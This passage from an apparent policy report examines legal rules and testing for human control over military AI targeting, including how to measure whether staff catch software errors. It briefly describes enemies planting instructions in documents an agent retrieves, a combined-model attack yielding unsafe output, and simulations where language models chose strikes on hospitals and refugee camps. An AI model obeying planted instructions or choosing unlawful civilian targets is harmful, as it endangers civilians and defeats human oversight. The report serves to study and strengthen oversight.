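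These duties fall on people, whether a sergeant or a program proposed the warehouse. The law doesn't explicitly require an officer to understand the software or spend a minimum time on a review, but the duty to do everything "feasible" can require some understanding. If one telephone call would have told the major that the program's developers had never used data from a farming district, she would struggle to argue that trusting its score was everything feasible. Much less is feasible if a launcher is about to fire. It is harder to say how the law should treat a headquarters that runs short of time because it took on more targets than its staff could check.

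The useful evidence of compliance is a record of what people examined before the strike, how old the information was, and what else they could have checked in the time. The United Nations investigators applied this kind of standard to Minab when they asked what the United States could feasibly have done to verify the building. The approval and result of a strike are not enough to show compliance. A staff that checked carefully may still bomb a potato store without breaking the law, and a staff that hits a real depot may have failed in its duty to verify.

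The duty to stop an attack is the closest the law comes to requiring control in this report's sense. In the earlier example, the analyst who recognised the farm cooperative's trucks could not reach anyone with the power to halt the mission. Article 57 does not specify whether his knowledge counts as the headquarters' knowledge. If it does, the headquarters failed in its duty, but the headquarters may have complied if the error has to be apparent to someone with authority.

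### Does a weapon review reach software that recommends?

Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds only parties to the Protocol, such as Britain. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons under its own policy. The evidence of compliance is a legal determination made before fielding and the tests that support it, but Article 36 does not require states to publish either.

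Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers a program that only ranks warehouses. Some say it doesn't, because such a program injures nobody, and maps, databases and intelligence summaries have always shaped attacks without a weapon review. Others argue that "means or method" is broader than "weapon", and that a program that determines which few of several thousand buildings an analyst looks at may affect who dies more than many parts of a missile do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating an AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. That argument applies better to a network of agents that decides when to strike than to a map on which an officer approves each target.

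In September 2026, a UN group of experts defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the old wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording may be looser. In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the component that identifies a target can change from one attack to the next, and Sari suggests that anything capable of feeding information to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and need a review under Article 36.

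The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, and Sari thinks it is unclear whether anyone intended the wider result. Even on his reading, the analysis software would fall under the definition because it is linked to an autonomous weapon. Software whose output always goes to an officer for approval would remain in dispute.

American practice draws a similar line between weapons and other systems. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, are to avoid extensive review. An official who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. This requirement gives busy officials a reason to approve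 requests. Under the memo, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permission to use it lawfully and safely.

A legal review done before an AI model is fielded may also become outdated if the supplier replaces the model three months later. A state could require a new review after each significant change, but it would have to decide whether a new threshold or data feed counts as significant.

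### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, the directive binds the department, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If an officer picks a warehouse from a list and fires a homing missile at it, the missile may fall under the directive, but the software that made the list does not.

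The directive requires reviews to ensure that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This allows the standard to cover different weapons, since a gun defending a ship may need a different level of human judgment from a drone searching a city. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon fails the standard.

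The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt, and these seem to include Aegis. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible Pentagon office, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

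Compliance with current rules consists mostly of design documents, test results and senior officials' signatures. These can show that operators are able to exercise judgment, but not whether they do. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot crew decides whether to fire, so the battery could pass such a review even if the crew habitually accepted whatever label the system displayed.

Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a yearly review after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and there has been no public sign since then that the Pentagon has issued it. The Pentagon could have issued it without an announcement, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April, but until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to what the policy requires.

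### The Senate's draft law

Congress may put some of this into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. It would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, which the Pentagon could not drop on its own. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

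The records would help most with decision support. An investigator could compare what the software relied on when it proposed the warehouse with what the approving officer saw. The provisions concern military AI as well as autonomous weapons, though a duty to provide manual control makes more sense for a drone than for software that produces a ranked list. How far they would apply to a system like Maven depends on which systems the final text covers.

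The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could begin to supply the error figures missing from the wars in Gaza and Iran. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The only outright ban on AI that the Arms Control Association describes in the draft covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. Most of the text follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and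 Elissa Slotkin had introduced separate proposals.

None of this binds the Pentagon yet. The final act was still pending at the beginning of October, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### The United Nations talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, their group of experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument.

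Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting (automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). They include a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood".

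Despite this apparent demand for comprehension, the group also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. A captain can understand the anticipated effects of an automatic gun without knowing how its software classifies a radar track. But an officer reading a target list needs to know why the program listed the warehouse, which is closer to what the deleted words covered.

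Governments also disagree about what the remaining text requires. Russia wants each state to choose the form of human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, though it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

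The November review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It did not start treaty negotiations. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A single party can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule.

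The elements are therefore not yet binding. They also define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that works without intervention by a human operator, so a headquarters where an officer approves every strike would mostly fall outside them, subject to Sari's point about networks. A treaty based on these elements could ban dangerous weapons without restricting the 20-second approval.

### Voluntary standards

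Of the current rules, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy most directly calls for people to understand the systems they use, but no court can enforce it. The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and it covers military AI in general, including decision support. States that endorse it agree that the people who use or approve such systems should have enough training to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

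Attendance at a course would be weak evidence that a state had met this commitment, because the declaration describes what the training should achieve. Better evidence would be that staff could afterwards identify cases in which their own system was likely to be wrong. The declaration sets no test or pass mark for this.

NATO's research organisation published a report on meaningful human control on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the report treats this control as a property of people, machines and organisations together, which needs attention throughout a system's life. It presents 17 approaches, from technical design to situation awareness and training. This view of control fits the evidence from Minab, where the problem involved an old database, an optional review and a staff that misunderstood its software.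 But the report is research and does not bind NATO members. A headquarters could also adopt several of the approaches without finding out whether its officers catch more mistakes.

### British policy

British policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The Ministry of Defence also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American directive's "appropriate levels", and "involvement" may be weaker than the directive's "judgment", since a person can be involved without deciding anything.

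In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. He added that this did not contradict government policy, according to the Greek site in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the debate as one about lifting a requirement that humans should always choose targets. The quoted policy contains no requirement that strict, and its wording is loose enough that Carns could be right that his position is consistent with it.

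The policy's wording concerns weapons, but much of what the ministry is buying is decision-support software. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that had won four-year contracts for such software under Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. The contracts cover the "Decide" stage, between sensing a target and striking it. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October a new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI".

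### Results and procedures

A rule can require either a result, such as a verified target or a user who understands the system, or a procedure, such as a review or a training course.

| Rule | Binds | Covers software that only recommends? | Result or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | All parties to a war | Yes, through the people who use it | A result: verification as far as feasible, and a halt when an error becomes apparent |
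| Article 36 | Parties to the Protocol | Disputed | A procedure, though it must reach a legal conclusion |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | No | Mostly a procedure, to ensure that a design allows judgment |
| Senate draft | Nobody yet | Possibly | Both: working controls and records, with a review |
| UN experts' elements | Nobody yet | Mostly not | A result in principle: control, and effects that people can understand |
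| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes | A result: training that produces understanding |
| British policy | British forces | Not by its wording | Unclear, because it does not define involvement |

Procedures are easier to enforce, since an inspector can quickly check whether an official signed a review. But the headquarters where the major approved the strike on the potato store could have followed every procedure. Her software was not a weapon under Directive 3000.09, and her lawyers may have decided that Article 36 did not cover it. Of the rules in force, only the duty to verify the target would have required someone there to find out how the program handled harvest traffic, and only if this was feasible before the strike.

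## What do current tests of military AI leave out?

Most procedures that current rules require end with an official's signature, usually based on tests. Tests can show a good deal about how software performs, but so far they have shown much less about the people who use it.

Richard and colleagues say that a sound case for fielding a system needs a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument explains why results under test conditions should hold in use. Someone outside the test organisation then decides whether to field the system, weighing this case alongside cost, schedule and how badly the troops need it.

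For the program that flagged the potato store, the claim might be that it recognises rocket depots in the district where the headquarters will use it. The evidence might be that it labelled 950 of 1,000 buildings correctly in a trial. The argument would have to be that those buildings resemble the ones in the district. If the trial took place where farmers don't move crops at night, the argument fails, even though the claim is reasonable and the trial result is accurate.

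Testers can easily leave out the argument because they can finish a test without writing it down. An average can then hide a period when the program makes many mistakes. Suppose the program labels 1,000 buildings a month, makes 600 mistakes in October, during the harvest, and makes none in the other 11 months. Over the year it is right 95 per cent of the time. Testers who worked from May to July would report 100 per cent accuracy, but staff on duty in October would be using a program that was right 40 per cent of the time.

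### Ninety-five per cent accurate

Even if the program is as accurate in use as it was in the trial, a score of 95 per cent doesn't show whether a staff will catch the 5 per cent of labels that are wrong. Suppose headquarters in two districts each review 1,000 labels, and 50 of each set are wrong. In the first district the mistakes are crude, such as a bus labelled as a rocket launcher, and the reviewers catch 45 of them. In the second, the mistakes are all potato stores labelled as depots, which they resemble from above, and the reviewers catch five. The first staff accepts five wrong labels and the second accepts 45, but a test of the program alone would give it the same score in both districts.

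A system's accuracy also depends on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading language models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but an officer who asks one model to summarise a report and to name the unit at a grid reference could still get an accurate summary and an invented unit.

### What 240 testing practices take for granted

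Richard and colleagues went through 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They looked for what each practice presupposes about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions. In their view, AI agents weaken all eight. The question is a practical one, since the Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for its Agent Network. (The review leaves out older machine learning, such as software that only recognises objects in drone video.)

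Three of the assumptions are weaker mainly because agents use tools. Testers assume they can sort a system's behaviour into kinds and test an example of each. But an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed, and two actions of the same kind can differ enormously in importance. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who counts both as "unit reassignments" might test only the harmless one.

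Testers also assume that they know what information the system will receive, but an agent chooses its own sources while it runs. Because a language model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction, an enemy could plant a document containing instructions for the agent, and checking the document's format would not catch it. The agent's choice of sources also makes test results harder to interpret. If the agent consults different databases when testers change the simulated weather, the testers can't easily tell which change affected its answer.

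Testers also assume that the system will stay connected to the same databases, platforms and tools. They can certify an agent with a particular set of these, but someone may add to the set after the agent is fielded. As soon as an ally's system joins a coalition network, for example, the certified list is out of date, and the new system brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules.

Another three assumptions concern stability. One is that repeating a test gives similar results. An agent builds each step on the last, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan. If each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of going as expected, all ten steps of a task will do so in only about 60 per cent of runs. Two staffs could give the same agent the same problem and receive different plans even if neither made a mistake.

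An agent with a memory can behave differently after a month of use even though its version number is the same. Current tests can miss this change because testers also assume that a result remains valid until someone changes the system. Militaries therefore test again when a new version arrives.

The last assumption about stability is that the system keeps pursuing the objective it had in the test. Agents divide a goal into smaller goals and reprioritize them as events unfold. A commander who sees the priorities change may be unable to tell whether the agent responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the order, because either could lead to the same new priorities.

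Delegating tasks to AI agents makes it less safe to assume that parts which work separately will also work together. In the review's planning scenario, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the plans may be based on different positions for the same troops. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they talked to each other. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. The experiment did not test a command system, but it shows that testing each model separately can miss a serious problem.

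The remaining assumption is that a human operator can serve as a control on the system.

### The officer who inherits a picture

Memory can affect both the system and its user. In one scenario, an agent maintains a map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group, and each officer who comes on watch inherits the map from the previous officer. The agent passes on its own inferences along with sensor data, without marking which is which.

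Suppose a radar picks up a vessel leaving port on Monday, and the agent infers from the vessel's course that it is carrying missiles. By Wednesday the map simply shows a missile supply ship. The officer on watch may think somebody has seen the cargo. The software hasn't changed since its test, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again. Wiping the agent's memory at every change of watch would restore the system the testers approved, but it would destroy the continuous picture the navy wanted the agent for.

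Richard and colleagues discuss a possible remedy, which is to keep a frozen copy of the system as tested and periodically give it some of the same information as the system in use. If their outputs differ, the memory accumulated by the system in use may be the cause. The comparison would not show which output was right, or whether the officer had noticed anything wrong with the map.

The review infers these weaknesses from how agents work and how testers describe their methods. It doesn't measure them in operational trials, and classified programmes may already have fixed some of them. The inference is fairly strong for memory and tool use, because an agent that remembers nothing and consults nothing new would be of little use. How much these weaknesses matter in a real headquarters is unknown.

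Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims, though many of the methods are not yet mature. Testers might show, for instance, that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that its results vary within a known range, and that software checks its most dangerous actions against fixed rules before they take effect. Some of the evidence could only come from use, so someone would have to keep reviewing the decision to field the system.

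### Why the review stops short of supervision

To serve as a control, an operator needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, and the awareness, authority and time to stop it. Richard and colleagues find that agents make it harder to assume that operators meet these conditions, but they assess possible testing methods only for the other seven assumptions they discuss.

They give two reasons. The first is that how well supervision works depends on both the operator and the system, so testing it requires experiments with people, and their review did not cover the methods for such experiments. The second is that nobody can judge whether an officer relies on an agent too much or too little without first knowing how well the agent performs, and there is no stable baseline if that performance keeps changing.

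The first reason is a limit on the scope of their work, which they acknowledge. The limit is a little surprising, because human-machine teaming was one of the eight areas they searched for testing practices. The second reason is persuasive for an agent whose memory changes every day, but less so for a simpler program like the one that flagged the potato store. A headquarters could leave that program unchanged for a week, work out how often it was wrong and count the errors that the staff caught. The result might go out of date quickly, but so would the result of any other test of a system that changes.

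Approval records can't replace such a test. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes a habit. They call supervision the largest gap in the research. They write that until there are criteria for supervision, the promise of human oversight rests on "the presence of an operator".

### Language models in simulated wars

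Most tests of language models for military planning also leave out human users. Drinkall describes several approaches. A Scale AI benchmark gives models 400 expert-written diplomatic crises and records which responses the models choose. Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play countries through several turns of a crisis and scored how far they escalated it.

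Drinkall adapted this last design to study targeting. In each simulation, one model plays six unnamed countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Every turn, each country chooses three actions from a list of 30, and the model then receives a summary of what happened. Fifteen of the listed actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

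He ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| | LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini-2.5 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

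Each model was run just 30 times, so the number of civilian strikes differed clearly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The number did not differ significantly by region.

Simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average for all three models (the second row divided by the first). The models therefore seem to have differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilian targets, and much less in what happened afterwards. One possible explanation is retaliation, because the same model played both the attacker and the victim.

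The models rarely made these choices. In each simulation, six countries take three actions per turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. A player choosing actions at random would attack civilian targets about 42 times, compared with 3.47 times for the worst model. But the list named the targets plainly, so a player who followed the law of armed conflict would not have attacked any hospital or refugee camp.

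The simulations also became more destructive as they went on. Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths based on three past attacks on similar targets, such as five for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected deaths per strike the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed this increase. The absolute numbers mean little, though, because they are based on so few attacks and don't account for factors like the time of day.

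Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is partly a choice about legal and moral risk. The results support that for these three models in this game. They are much weaker evidence about current military systems, because the models are old by late 2026 and none had been adapted for military use. Drinkall notes that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers given the same list would have done better.

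### From a model's choices to a staff's decisions

In these simulations, no staff review the model's choice of target, so when it picks a hospital, the attack goes ahead. In a headquarters, a validation board, a lawyer and a commander would normally have a chance to refuse. A simulation can therefore help estimate how many bad proposals a model would send to reviewers, but not how many the reviewers would catch.

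Drinkall's benchmark also tests only one kind of bad proposal, in which the target is correctly labeled as something that should not be struck. An attentive reviewer would need only a few seconds to reject a target labeled "refugee camp". The school in Minab, however, was in the database as a Guard facility. A model that never chose anything labeled "school" could still have recommended it, and a reviewer who read the entry would have found nothing obviously wrong. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore offer little protection against a mistake like Minab.

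A model's bad proposal might influence staff officers even if they reject it. After removing a hospital from the target list, they could see the railway station below it as moderate by comparison and approve a strike they would otherwise have questioned. It is unknown whether this happens, and simulations that contain only models cannot show whether it does. Drinkall suggests comparing the targets that people choose with those that models choose. This would provide the missing baseline, but it would leave out officers who use a model's advice to reach their own decision.

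### Who is left to do the testing

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, independently assesses whether weapons work before troops depend on them. In operational tests, ordinary military users operate a system in realistic conditions, so these tests are an obvious place to check whether a staff catches software's mistakes.

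On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. It forecast savings of more than $300 million a year and cited an internal review that had found redundant work.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported a count of the office's authorised civilian posts by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. There were 126 posts before the order, of which 106 were filled, and 30 after it, a cut of about three-quarters. News reports often say that the order halved the office. That figure comes from an earlier statement by a defence official, who put the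 staff at 94 before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

The office has since recovered some posts. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 civilian positions in January 2026. Its rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because they omit units that the office later closed. The office has lost about half its civilian posts if the starting figure was 89, or nearly two-thirds if it was 126.

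Some of the lost expertise probably relates to AI. The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), though other staff may have taken over part of its work. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the office called for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, including those for AI.

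The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. It is unclear whether Maven is among the 173. The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast acquisition route called the middle tier. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some testing requirements. They also said they had taken on programmes outside their expertise. For about two months after contractor support stopped, staff had trouble accessing test data.

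GAO heard warnings that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults. Military Times notes that GAO's audit did not confirm any such case. This is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office is less likely to find such faults.

The Pentagon could improve its testing practices as well as its staffing. In an earlier audit, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers join programmes early and that users keep giving feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not acted on any of them, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The members also complained that all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the office has tested.

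If some evidence about AI agents can only be gathered by using them, the Pentagon also needs people to look for mistakes after the agents are fielded. Its civilian harm specialists could do some of that work, but few remain after Hegseth's cuts.

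## What should an assessment measure, and how can it be run?

The same targeting program can be safe in one headquarters and dangerous in another, so an assessment of human control has to test a particular staff using a particular version of the software under the procedures they would follow in an operation. The result applies only to that combination. If half the staff rotate out or an engineer changes a threshold in the software, at least part of the test needs repeating.

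*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which an overseer needs four things to be effective: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two are close to control and comprehension. The other two matter because an officer who has a stop button and understands the software well can still approve a file without proper review when she is exhausted or wants to clear the queue before handover. Questionnaires are unlikely to reveal this, so assessors have to watch what people do as well as ask what they know.

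### What users understand

The most direct way to test comprehension is to stop an exercise and ask questions. The best-known method of this kind is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The organisers freeze the exercise at moments participants can't predict and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They compare the answers with those of experts who know the whole scenario. In one flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions during six pauses of up to five minutes, and turned away from the instruments so they couldn't look up the answers.

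*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 reviews covering 38 measurement tools and found the most evidence for SAGAT, which pauses the work to ask questions. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, for example between people with more and less expertise, in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure was 64 per cent for a rival method that asks questions while the work continues. These results support a method only if the researchers' expectations were right. The evidence on SAGAT's reliability is thin, and reviewers disagree about whether the pauses disturb people's work, although none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any.

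Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, but Moens and colleagues report that these ratings mostly don't match the results of direct questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded at a task tend to rate themselves highly even if they understood little. The major who approved the strike on the potato store would probably have rated her own awareness highly that night. Eye tracking can show whether she looked at the image of the roof, but not how she interpreted it.

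SAGAT is practical with a real staff. Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016), in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, used it in a two-week exercise with an American division headquarters and two brigades, one of them British. Twice a day, questions appeared on each person's screen, such as whether they had troops in contact and what the enemy would attack in the next two hours. Subject-matter experts running the scenario helped establish the correct answers. The questions came at predetermined times, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have prepared.

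In the second week, people who sent email to many colleagues tended to know less about the battle. Buchler and colleagues could not tell whether writing the emails distracted the senders or the senders wrote because they lacked information. Either way, a staff can have a good average score while the people who pass information around are poorly informed. Assessors should therefore report results for each post as well as for the whole headquarters.

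A person could answer all those questions correctly without knowing anything about the software. Before the attack on Iran, assessors could usefully have asked Central Command's staff whether Maven checked how old its records were. Assessors can also ask users to predict what the system will do next.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) asked both kinds of question in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, a study in which 60 people played a surveillance game alongside an AI-controlled aircraft. One group first read a six-page description of the AI, another practised with it, and a third did neither. When the researchers paused the game to ask about the aircraft's positions and damage, the groups scored about the same. After the game, participants predicted how the AI would behave in three situations.

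One question was whether the AI would fly to a single nearby target or a distant cluster. Of those who had read the description, 60 per cent answered correctly, compared with 47 per cent of those who had practised and 45 per cent of the rest. There were only two possible answers, so no group did much better than guessing. But 90 per cent of those who had practised correctly predicted whether the AI would make detours on its way to an assigned area. The differences between the groups' total scores were not statistically significant, and three questions are too few to measure anyone's understanding. Still, people who could predict the AI's route often couldn't predict its choice of target, so practice with a system may leave large gaps in understanding.

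A headquarters could run a longer version with 50 files whose labels the organisers have hidden. Officers would predict which buildings the program would flag and which of those flags would be wrong. If the program normally flags one building in 20, an officer who always predicts "no flag" on a typical mix of files will be right 95 per cent of the time without understanding anything, so about half the files should be ones that it flags. Predicting the mistakes is more important than predicting the flags, because the major gains little from knowing that the potato store will score 91 unless she also knows that the score is too high.

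### Seeded errors and rejected advice

An officer who can describe the program's weaknesses may still miss them during a shift. Organisers can test for this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes they place in the system's output to see whether users catch them. According to Richard and colleagues, engineers have long introduced faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Organisers can alter a correct target file or reuse a mistake that the software made in an earlier trial. They keep a list of the errors and make sure that no false target can leave the exercise network.

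As the earlier comparison of two districts showed, the catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. A good set of test errors would include plausible misidentifications, records years out of date, and omissions, such as a clinic missing from the map. Omissions test whether the staff notice a problem when the software gives no warning.

Organisers should also note where the evidence of each error was. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and asks whether the person can detect them. If nothing in the file or on the officer's other screens pointed to the mistake, the problem is the information the headquarters provides, and telling the officer to concentrate won't help.

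A staff that rejected everything would catch every error, so the assessment must also count how often the staff reject correct advice. For individual users, the best method is to ask for their own judgment before they see the software's. Assessors can then count the cases in which the person was wrong, the software was right and the person didn't switch. The West Point figures seem to have included people who were right from the start. A whole staff reviewing finished files can't easily give its own judgment first, so assessors count the sound nominations it rejects. They need to check some of these rejections, because a reviewer may have found a real error that the organisers missed.

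A low rejection rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show on its own whether staff are catching the software's mistakes. Suppose two headquarters each review 1,000 nominations and reject ten. In the first, the software made ten mistakes and the staff caught them all. In the second, it made 100 mistakes and the staff caught ten. Both have a rejection rate of 1 per cent, but the second approved 90 wrong targets. Richard and colleagues recommend recording why operators reject recommendations. This helps somewhat, because a reason such as "These trucks belong to the farm cooperative" shows that someone examined the file, but it doesn't show how carefully staff read the files they approved.

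### A worked exercise

All the results in this example are invented. A headquarters with 20 reviewers runs three sessions. Each has 1,200 nominations, of which 1,140 are sound and 60 contain seeded errors. Reviewers have 12 minutes for each nomination in one session, six in another and three in the other, so together they handle 100, 200 or 400 an hour.

| | 100 an hour | 200 an hour | 400 an hour |
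|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, out of 60 | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) | 24 (40%) |
| Sound nominations rejected, out of 1,140 | 57 (5%) | 57 (5%) | 57 (5%) |
| All rejections, out of 1,200 | 111 (9.3%) | 102 (8.5%) | 81 (6.8%) |
| d′ | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Missed errors rise from six in the slowest session to 36 in the fastest, while the overall rejection rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Someone who saw only the rejection rate might not notice anything wrong.

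The last row, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well people or machines pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error. Suppose each file arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong files arouse more on average than sound ones, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero can't tell wrong files from sound ones at all. The formula is:

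d′ = z(share of errors rejected) − z(share of sound nominations rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and −1.64 for 5 per cent. At the slowest tempo, d′ is therefore 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. At the middle tempo it is 0.67 + 1.64, or 2.3, and at the fastest it is −0.25 + 1.64, or 1.4.

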